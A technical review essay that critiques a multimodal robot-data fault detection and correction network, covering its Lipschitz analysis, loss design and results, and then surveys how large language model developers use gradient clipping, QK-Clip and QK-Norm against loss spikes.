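The network monitors industrial robots. Each sample pairs a color image of 256 × 256 pixels with sensor readings such as joint angles. One dataset shows a robot arm picking up and placing objects, simulated in the physics program MuJoCo. The other two show welding stations, one with a single robot and one with two robots. All three datasets are synthetic, according to the same researchers' paper on the data, *Performance benchmarking of multimodal data-driven approaches in industrial settings*. The researchers create faults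 by damaging the image or the readings, for example by covering part of the image, and leave at least one of the two intact.

Two encoders compress the image and the readings into codes, which are lists of a few hundred numbers. A detector uses the codes to classify the sample as faulty or clean. A four-layer corrector turns faulty codes into repaired ones, and two decoders rebuild the image and the readings. In the proposed factory system, samples classified as clean skip the corrector.

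The network joins the two codes end to end instead of adding them. In *Stabilizing Multimodal Autoencoders* (2025), the same researchers prove that joining gives a lower Lipschitz constant. If two encoders have constants 3 and 4 and read separate inputs, joining their codes gives a constant of 4 and adding them gives up to 5. (The theorem gives 5 and 7, which would be right if both encoders read the same input.) Joining still reconstructed real recordings of a robot less accurately, with a test error of 0.338 compared with 0.259 for adding.

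### Why a detector needs a minimum sensitivity

Suppose a fault changes the input by a distance n, and the code has to move by at least m before the detector can notice. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant K, the code moves by at most K × n. The detector can therefore notice the fault only if

K ≥ m / n

The experiments use m = 0.5, so a fault of size 0.1 requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 5, and a fault of size 0.01 requires at least 50. The corrector, by contrast, should give a faulty sample and its clean version the same code. One tight limit on every layer would help the corrector but make the detector miss small faults.

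This minimum applies to every network, because moving two inputs at distance n to codes at distance m is by definition a stretch of m/n. Altinses and Schwung incorrectly state that it applies only if the network has a global Lipschitz limit.

An encoder can reach the minimum and still miss faults, because it can stretch one direction by a factor of 5 while ignoring every fault in another. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues had already tried to keep a network from ignoring changes in its input in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), where they trained classifiers to recognise inputs unlike their training data. A constant function satisfies any Lipschitz limit, so they used a penalty that pushes the size of a derivative with respect to the input towards 1, from above and below. On a two-dimensional test problem, this two-sided penalty made the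 network sensitive enough, while a penalty on large derivatives alone didn't. They call their explanation of this result speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the derivative.

A stronger condition sets a lower bound on a function's smallest stretch factor, called its inverse Lipschitz constant. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) recommends controlling this constant so that outliers stay distinguishable from ordinary data. If the constant is at least m/n, every fault of size n or more moves the code by at least m. The image encoder can't meet this condition for all possible images, because it compresses almost 200,000 numbers into a few hundred, and any continuous function that does this gives some different images the same code.

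The required constant also depends on the scale of the codes, much as Béthune and colleagues point out for a classifier's scores. Dividing all the codes by 5 lowers K from 5 to 1 and the distance m from 0.5 to 0.1, but a detector whose threshold falls by the same factor catches the same faults. Detection depends on how far a fault moves the code compared with the ordinary differences between clean samples, so a high Lipschitz constant alone is not evidence of a good detector.

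### How faults spread through a layer

Altinses and Schwung also choose layer types to help detect faults. A dense layer connects every input to every output, while a convolutional layer connects each input only to a few nearby outputs. A local fault should therefore change the whole code after a dense layer but only part of it after a convolutional one.

Suppose the weights are random and independent, with mean 0 and variance v, and four inputs are each wrong by 1. In a dense layer, every output changes, with an expected squared change of 4v. In a convolutional layer where each faulty input affects five outputs and no two affect the same one, only 20 outputs change, each with an expected squared change of v.

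According to the paper's theorem, if the weight variances are equal, the average change per affected output is at least as large in the convolutional layer as in the dense layer, which would make a fault easier to detect. In the example, the convolutional average is smaller, v against 4v, because a dense output receives the errors of all the faulty inputs, while a convolutional output receives at most the same errors and usually fewer. The two averages are equal if only one input is faulty. Common ways of setting the starting weights give larger weights to layers with fewer connections per output, which could make the conclusion true in practice, but the theorem assumes equal variances.

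The claim that convolutional layers keep a fault local is sound, and a measurement on 150 test samples is consistent with it. Local faults changed nearly all the numbers in the sensor code but only separate blocks of the camera code. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of layer type, because the two encoders process different kinds of data, and the sensor encoder has convolutional layers in the description of the experiment but is called dense in the discussion of the results.

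### Training in two stages

In the first stage, the encoders and decoders train for 200 epochs to reproduce clean samples. Altinses and Schwung leave out faulty samples because training the encoders to remove faults would make them insensitive to faults, and the codes would then contain little for the detector to find. They then freeze the encoder and decoder weights.

The second stage trains the corrector for another 200 epochs on pairs of clean and faulty samples. Its loss has three parts:

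- The reconstruction error measures how far the decoded image and readings are from the clean ones.
- The similarity loss is the squared distance between the codes of the clean and the faulty sample after correction. It has a weight of 1.
- The contrastive loss pushes the clean and faulty codes at least 0.5 apart. It equals the shortfall if they are closer and zero otherwise, and it has a weight of 0.1.

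The formulas apply both the similarity and contrastive losses to the same two codes after the corrector. If the distance between the codes is d, the weighted losses add up to 0.1 × (0.5 − d) + d², which is lowest at d = 0.05. These two losses would therefore leave the codes separated by only a tenth of the 0.5 margin. The text places the contrastive loss before the corrector, where separating the codes makes sense, but the encoders are frozen at that point, so the loss couldn't change any weight.

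If the distances are computed as written, the reported values are inconsistent with the first reading. A contrastive loss between 0.15 and 0.18 implies an average distance of at least 0.32, so the average squared distance must be at least 0.10, but the reported similarity loss is only 0.027 to 0.038. The second reading is also wrong, because the contrastive loss fell during training. The experiments must have used a third arrangement, in which the contrastive loss acts on some trained layers of its own.

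### The two Jacobian penalties

Altinses and Schwung motivate their layer-specific limits with a bound on how a network f responds to an input change δ:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖ + ½ × H × ‖δ‖²

Here K is the network's Lipschitz constant, and H is the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian, which limits how fast the Jacobian changes between inputs. They conclude that noise raises a network's effective Lipschitz constant. They advise a low H for the corrector and a moderately higher H in some layers of the detector.

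The second term is unnecessary because K × ‖δ‖ already bounds the change by definition. Noise can't raise K, which covers every pair of inputs, noisy or not. The formula becomes useful if K is replaced by the local sensitivity at x. For example, x² has a slope of 0 at x = 0, and its slope changes at a rate of H = 2. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by 0.01, which equals the second term.

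The theorem also doesn't cover the corrector, because it uses ReLU activations. The Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps where the input to a ReLU crosses zero, and *LipBaB* (2021) notes that it is undefined at that point. The slope of a single ReLU is 0 at −0.001 and 1 at 0.001, a change of 1 over a distance of 0.002, or a ratio of 500. Moving the two points closer to zero from either side raises the ratio without limit, so no finite H exists.

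Altinses and Schwung derive two penalties from this analysis. They penalise the sum of the squared entries of each corrector layer's Jacobian. For a layer with a diagonal weight matrix with entries 3 and 1, the penalty is 10 if both units are active and 9 if ReLU blocks the second. The penalty therefore works like weight decay on the active units, lowering the layer's sensitivity without setting a limit on it.

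For each encoder layer, they penalize the squared difference between its Jacobians at the clean and the faulty input. This penalty has no effect in the second stage, because the encoder's weights are frozen and the penalty is constant for each pair of samples. Even with a trainable encoder, it wouldn't raise sensitivity, because the penalty is lowest when the Jacobian is the same at both inputs, and this is true of an encoder that ignores its input. The two-sided penalty of van Amersfoort and colleagues does discourage such an encoder.

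It's also unclear whether the experiments used either penalty. The training loss in the paper's theory includes both, but the loss listed for the experiments has only the reconstruction, similarity and contrastive terms.

### Amplifying some gradients and clipping them all

The paper's training algorithm is meant to make chosen layers more sensitive while clipping keeps training stable. Each step works as follows:

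1. Compute the loss on a batch and the parameter gradient of the whole network.
2. Multiply the gradients of the chosen layers by 3.
3. Compute the length of the whole gradient, including the amplified part.
4. If the length is above 1, scale the whole gradient down to length 1.
5. Move the weights against the result, multiplied by the step size.

Suppose the network has two weights. Weight a is in a chosen layer, equals 2 and has a gradient of −0.6. Weight b is in another layer, equals 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.8. The full gradient has length 1, so clipping alone would leave it unchanged. Amplification triples a's gradient, which makes the full gradient (−1.8, 0.8), with length 1.97. Clipping then shrinks it back to length 1, giving (−0.91, 0.41). With a step size of 0.1, a rises to 2.091 and b falls to 0.459. Without amplification, a would have risen to 2.06 and b fallen to 0.42.

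The chosen weight thus moves about 1.5 times as far, not 3 times, and the other weight moves half as far as before. Once the gradient is long enough to be clipped, amplification only changes each layer's portion of a fixed-length step.

Amplification moves the weights further in the direction set by the loss, so it can either raise or lower a layer's local Lipschitz constant. Altinses and Schwung state that it raises the constant of the chosen layers, but if the gradient of a were 0.6 instead of −0.6, amplification would make a fall to 1.909 rather than 1.94, and the layer would lose sensitivity faster. Amplification also has no effect once the gradient is zero, so it doesn't change which weights are solutions. In plain gradient descent, it is the same as using a larger step size for the chosen layers. That can affect which solution training reaches, but not in a predictable direction.

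The effect of amplification also depends on the optimizer. The algorithm uses plain gradient descent, while the first stage of training used Adam, and the researchers don't name the optimizer for the second stage. If the second stage also used Adam, which cancels a constant factor such as 3, amplification could affect training only by changing how strongly clipping scales each batch.

They also claim that clipping at a threshold bounds the Jacobian by that threshold, but clipping bounds only the length of each update. They measured a detector constant above 2 in a network trained with a threshold of 1, which contradicts the claim if the constant measures sensitivity, as they assume.

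Earlier evidence for amplifying gradients concerns accuracy. In *Gradient Amplification*, Basodi, Ji and colleagues (2020) multiplied the gradient as it passed backwards through randomly chosen layers of three image classifiers, to keep it from vanishing before it reached the early layers. On CIFAR-10, a factor of about 2 worked best. With factors above 5, the networks did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes did worse. Their best 18-layer network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, compared with an average of 92.5% over five ordinary runs. But they chose that network from many amplified versions by its test accuracy, which exaggerates the gain, and they did not measure sensitivity.

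### Results on repair and detection

Altinses and Schwung compared their network with six of their research group's earlier models for repairing faulty data. The table gives the errors on test data, multiplied by 100. The combined error is the sum of the camera error and the sensor error.

| Dataset | Combined error, new network | Combined error, best rival | Camera error, new network | Camera error, best rival |
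|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 0.523 | 0.835 | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| One welding robot | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Two welding robots | 0.855 | 0.945 | 0.078 | 0.020 |

The new network's combined error was 37% lower than the best rival's on MuJoCo, 15% lower with one welding robot and 10% lower with two. The MuJoCo gain may be slightly larger, because the rival's score seems to contain a mistake. Its camera and sensor errors, 0.125 and 0.779, add up to 0.904, but the reported total is 0.835. The two-robot gain may be due to chance, because the gap of 0.09 is smaller than the spread of about 0.15 that the researchers report for each model.

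Nearly all of the combined error comes from the sensors, so the total barely reflects the camera error. On the two-robot data, the new network's camera error was almost four times that of the competing network that did best on images. Altinses and Schwung attribute this to the competing network's focus on images at the expense of the sensors. That network's sensor error was indeed higher (0.981 against 0.777), but an engineer who mainly needs the camera images would still do better with it.

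The detector sorted samples into clean ones, sensor faults and camera faults, with an average F1 score of 0.933. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Precision was above 99% for both kinds of fault, but the detector classified 15.9% of sensor faults and 13.9% of camera faults as clean. In the proposed factory system, these faults would skip the corrector and reach the machines that use the data.

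The detector raised a false alarm for about one clean sample in 1,000, and Altinses and Schwung describe the system as producing virtually no false alarms. The share of alarms that are wrong also depends on how common faults are. If 10 of every 1,000 samples were faulty, the detector would catch eight or nine of them and raise about one false alarm, so roughly one alarm in ten would be wrong.

### What the sensitivity graph measures

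To show that the layers differ as intended, Altinses and Schwung plot estimated Lipschitz constants during training. The corrector's estimate is about 0.01 and the detector's stays above 2. They conclude that the corrector is a contraction and the detector is sensitive.

A corrector with a true Lipschitz constant of 0.01 could hardly work, because it would map two clean codes that are 10 apart to points at most 0.1 apart. The frozen decoders learned from codes at their original distances, so they would rebuild nearly the same image and readings for every sample. But in a plot, the repaired codes cover the same region as the clean ones and keep their clusters.

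A good corrector doesn't need to be a contraction. Suppose a code has two numbers, one for the robot's position and one that is 0 unless there is a fault. The ideal corrector keeps the first number and sets the second to 0. This removes the fault completely, but the corrector's Lipschitz constant is 1 because the distance between two positions doesn't change.

The graph therefore probably shows something other than the Lipschitz constant. The 2026 paper doesn't define its estimate, but Altinses and Schwung's 2025 paper describes two. The first is the largest size of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs. The second divides the change in the gradient across random pairs of inputs by the distance between the inputs in each pair, which measures how fast the sensitivity changes. The 2025 paper's algorithm computes the second. The ideal corrector has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its second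 estimate would be 0 although its Lipschitz constant is 1. A value of 0.01 would fit an almost linear corrector.

The results in the 2025 paper also suggest this. The autoencoder that reconstructed its data best had an estimated overall constant close to zero. An autoencoder that reconstructs well has to preserve the differences between its inputs, so its true constant can't be close to zero. If the 2026 graph uses the same estimate, it shows that the detector's slope varies more than the corrector's, but not which of them is more sensitive.

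### Which findings hold up

The repair results don't depend on the theory of clipping and Jacobians, so they hold even where that theory fails. On MuJoCo, Altinses and Schwung also trained the network without spectral normalisation, clipping or amplification. The combined error rose from 0.523 to 0.645, a difference almost three times the spread of either result. Together, the controls therefore seem to help on this dataset.

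But the controls account for less than half of the improvement over the competing methods. Without them, the network still beat the best competitor's 0.835 by 0.19, out of a total gain of 0.31. The two-stage training may explain much of that 0.19, though no experiment isolates its effect.

Removing the three controls together also can't show which of them helped. Testing every combination would take eight versions of the network. Only spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, while clipping and amplification may have helped just by changing the size of the training steps. The sensitivity graph probably doesn't show Lipschitz constants, in which case there is no measurement of whether the three controls made the corrector less sensitive.

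The conflict between detection and correction appears in the experiments as well as in the theory. When the researchers increased the weight of the similarity loss relative to the contrastive loss, correction improved and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 84.5%. With equal weights, detection accuracy was just above 91%. Several of their graphs show this trade-off, so its direction is believable, but its size is less certain. In one graph, the F1 score is below 0.80 when the similarity loss has at least ten times the weight of the contrastive loss, but the researchers reported an F1 score of 0.933 in the main experiments, where the similarity loss had exactly ten times the weight.

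Altinses and Schwung list resolving this trade-off as a contribution, but these results show that the network still has it. If the detector had its own layers and read only the frozen codes, the weighting of the two losses could not affect it, so it must depend on weights that the corrector's losses also train. Giving the detector and corrector separate weights would remove this source of conflict, but the experiments don't test this.

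## Weight and gradient clipping in large language model training

Developers of large language models routinely clip gradients, and since 2025 some have also limited the weights that produce attention scores. Their technical reports describe runs far larger than any of the experiments above, but such runs are usually too expensive to repeat with only the clipping changed. So if a clipped run has no loss spikes, clipping may not be the reason. Comparing two reports can't isolate the effect of one setting either, because developers also choose their own architecture, data, optimizer and step size.

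### What loss spikes look like

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the training of Ling, a model with about 300 billion parameters, and distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm. Wide spikes last longer and can push benchmark results close to random guessing. Ling's developers found spikes hard to eliminate, so they skip the affected update and mix its data back into later batches.

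The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models counts loss spikes with a fixed rule it introduced for *K2-V2* (2025). The rule subtracts the recent median loss from the current loss and divides the difference by the size of a typical fluctuation. A result above 5 counts as a spike.

The team later applied this rule to the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. In the first phase of that model's training, half of the spikes lasted at most four steps. One wide spike raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers did what they call a rollback: they discarded that stretch and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

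Some loss spikes recurred after a restart. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. When the engineers resumed from step 199,500, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps of it. Training got past this point after they rolled back to step 196,000. The weights at step 199,500 were therefore probably already fragile, and the data only triggered the spike.

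### How growing attention scores can cause a spike

A transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel. Each one is called a head and has its own query and key weights. A head computes its attention scores by taking the dot products of its queries and keys and dividing them by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query.

If two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 5, softmax gives the first 99.3% of the weight. A training step that changes the query weights by 1% might lower the first score by 0.1, which barely changes the attention weights. If the scores are 1,000 and 995, the attention weights are the same, but a 1% change might lower the first score by 10, giving the second token 99.3% of the weight. The attention head's output then switches from one token to the other in a single step, so later layers receive input unlike what they were trained on, and the loss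 can jump.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) links this growth to the spectral norms of the weights. The dot product of a query and a key can't exceed

‖x₁‖ × ‖x₂‖ × σ(W_q) × σ(W_k)

where x₁ and x₂ are the token vectors and W_q and W_k are the query and key matrices. Normalisation keeps the token vectors bounded, so the scores can grow without limit only if the spectral norms do. Tripling both norms allows scores nine times as high.

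Moonshot's researchers saw exploding scores more often with Muon than with AdamW. They hypothesize that this is because all the singular values of a Muon update are equal. Such an update would push in many directions at once, so it would be more likely to further stretch a direction that the weights already stretch.

Weight decay limits the growth, but not tightly enough. Moonshot multiplies each Muon update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, to match the size of Adam's updates. For a matrix whose longer side equals the length of the model's token vectors, 7,168, a decay of 0.1 then limits the spectral norm to 2 × √7,168, or about 169. Two matrices near that limit would allow scores far above 1,000.

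### MuonClip

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts after every Muon update, and the company calls the combination MuonClip. For each head, the training program records the largest attention score in the current batch, S_max, and compares it with a threshold τ. It then computes

γ = min(1, τ / S_max)

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. With τ = 100 and a largest score of 125, γ is 0.8, so both sets of weights shrink by a factor of about 0.894 and the score of 125 becomes 100. Part of each key in Kimi K2 is shared by all the heads. QK-Clip leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching query weights by the full γ instead.

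Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Moonshot trained it with τ = 100 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 231,000 steps at 67 million tokens per batch. The company reports no loss spikes, and its graph of the loss at every step shows none, though it omits the very beginning of training.

QK-Clip was active only during the first 70,000 steps, when 12.7% of the heads exceeded the threshold at least once. After that, every head's largest score stayed below 100, so the last 70% of the run had no clipping of the query and key weights, and no spikes. The early clipping may have led the model to weights that keep the scores low, or the scores might have settled on their own.

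In a smaller model with 53 billion parameters, trained with Muon alone, the largest scores passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps, which makes it less likely that Kimi K2's scores would have stayed moderate without the limit. Moonshot also trained two matched models with 3 billion parameters, one with QK-Clip at a strict threshold of 30 and one without it. Their validation losses were nearly identical, so the limit did little harm to learning at that scale, but this comparison did not test whether QK-Clip prevents spikes.

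### A limit that depends on behaviour

QK-Clip is a layer-specific limit on weights that shrinks only the heads whose scores on real text grow too large. A spectral cap, by contrast, acts on any matrix whose norm is too high, whatever the data.

QK-Clip rescales a head's query and key weights only when its attention scores get too high, so these matrices can have large spectral norms without triggering it. Suppose a query matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 30, but no token vector in the training text points that way. The scores stay low and QK-Clip leaves the weights unchanged, yet an unusual input could produce a very high score. QK-Clip also doesn't limit the value matrices or the feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't bound the network's Lipschitz constant or provide a certified radius.

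Even where it applies, the limit still allows attention that is effectively all or nothing. If one token's score is 100 above another's, the ratio of their attention weights is e¹⁰⁰. But the limit does make attention less likely to switch from one token to another in a single training step, because a 1% change moves a score of 100 by about 1, whereas it would move a score of 1,000 by 10.

Global gradient clipping scales all layers' gradients by the same factor, so it can't target an attention head whose scores are growing. It may not even take effect during the growth, because little gradient flows back through the head once one token dominates. When that token has 99.99% of the attention weight, the derivative of the weight with respect to the token's score is only about 0.0001. Muon can still keep changing the weights because its update norm is fixed.

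### Normalising queries and keys

The main alternative is QK-Norm, which rescales every query and key to a fixed size before taking their dot product. If each has 128 entries with a root mean square of 1, no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. Unlike QK-Clip's limit, this bound holds for every input, including those given to the model after training. Some versions also multiply the scores by a learned factor, which loosens the bound.

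QK-Norm doesn't limit sensitivity either. Scaling a query from length 0.01 to 11.3 also magnifies any small change perpendicular to it about 1,100 times.

Moonshot ruled out QK-Norm because its attention design never rebuilds the full keys during inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) normalises the queries and the stored keys and values, which its attention design allows, so it trains with Muon and omits QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps QK-Clip and adapts it to a design in which several query heads share one key head.

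*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) shows that the way a model normalises its queries and keys also matters. Under Muon, scores kept growing in a few heads because the model normalised all the heads in a layer together. This fixes only their total size, so in a layer of 32 heads with 128 entries each, one head could account for almost all of it and reach scores of 362 instead of 11.3. The growth stopped when the developers normalised each head separately and kept all other settings the same, but they did not use this version for their main results.

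The most detailed account of QK-Norm fixing a training run comes from Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model using AdamW. The model's gradient norm was typically about 0.2, and large gradients often came just before a loss spike. At step 56,400, the engineers lowered their clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. The spikes continued, so they also began clipping Adam's final updates and skipping steps whose updates were unusually large. These measures made the spikes milder but did not eliminate them. According to Marin's log, jumps in update size always came before the loss spikes.

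Around step 80,000, the loss jumped and did not recover. The engineers restarted from the 80,000-step checkpoint with a rebuilt optimizer state, which helped for only a few thousand steps. They tried again with Muon, which also failed. They then added QK-Norm to the same weights and gradually raised the step size again. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens and did not spike during the next 80,000 steps.

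The failed restarts from the same checkpoint make this stronger evidence than a single successful run, though they are only rough controls because the optimizer settings also differed. Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run were stable without QK-Norm, so it isn't always necessary.

### Gradient clipping thresholds and reported spikes

Published thresholds for global gradient clipping range from 0.1 to 1.0, but a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the typical gradient norm. If the norm is typically 0.2, a threshold of 1.0 rarely clips anything.

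| Model | Global clipping threshold | How often it acted | Reported instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* (2025), 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.1 | Almost every step | No major loss spikes |
| Marin, 32 billion, before QK-Norm | 1.0, then 0.2 | Not reported | Frequent spikes, one without recovery |
| *OPEN-1B* (2026) | 1.0 | 0.16% of steps after warm-up | Two gradients above 5 |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375 billion, phase 1 | 1.0 | 1.5% of steps | 267 spikes, 29 rollbacks |
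| *K2-Horizon*, 375 billion, phase 2 | 1.0 | 0.5% of steps | 109 spikes, 11 rollbacks |
| *K2-Horizon*, 7 billion | 1.0 | Not reported | 509 spikes, 43 rollbacks |

The spike counts for K2-Horizon include spikes from stretches of training that the engineers later discarded. Only the K2 Team used its statistical rule to count spikes, so the counts aren't comparable with the other descriptions.

Apertus had the tightest threshold and a very stable run, but this doesn't show that tight clipping prevents spikes, because Marin's spikes continued with a threshold of 0.2, which was also close to the usual length of its gradients. Apertus also used an Adam-family optimizer, which cancels a constant gradient scale, so clipping at almost every step hardly limited how far the weights moved. Its developers chose 0.1 because their optimizer keeps a long history of past gradients, which makes it more sensitive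 to the threshold. They noticed no effect on the finished models and left open whether such strict clipping was necessary.

K2-Horizon's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same batches with the same clipping threshold of 1.0, but the smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one had 105. The smaller model used twice the step size, which may explain part of the difference.

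Clipping by gradient norm may also act too late. The K2 Team tested whether the norm predicts a spike in its largest model. A one-standard-deviation rise in the log of the norm during the ten steps before nearly doubled the odds of a spike, while rises 11 to 100 steps before had no measurable effect. The team adds that the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

OPEN-1B's engineers went beyond clipping and skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice in about 81,000 steps. A controlled study of smaller models, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), found that skipping the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spikes. Across five pairs of runs with matched random seeds, adding learned scaling factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced both the spikes and the growth of the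 model's output scores. Attention scores are therefore probably not the only source of spikes.

### Stability and sensitivity to inputs

The developers judge these runs by training loss, gradient and weight norms, attention scores and the number of rollbacks. Their accounts of training don't include input Jacobians, Lipschitz constants or tests of how much small input changes affect the outputs, so they are evidence only about the stability of training.

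Newhouse and colleagues note that a network's response to a change in its early weights depends on how strongly its later layers amplify their input. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₂w₁x, for example, a large w₂ makes the output more sensitive to both w₁ and x. The researchers regard QK-Norm and MuonClip as patches for exploding attention scores and think that Lipschitz limits like those on their 145-million-parameter transformer might be a more direct remedy.

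Smaller steps can also make training more stable even if the network remains highly sensitive. K2-Horizon's smallest model was the only one of the six whose step size decayed during the main stage of training, and 91% of its spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% in the other runs.

The K2 Team has published 380 checkpoints from its six models, along with the training logs. Anyone with enough computing power could use them to measure sensitivity directly, by estimating the input Jacobian at different stages of training, and compare runs with many spikes to runs with few.
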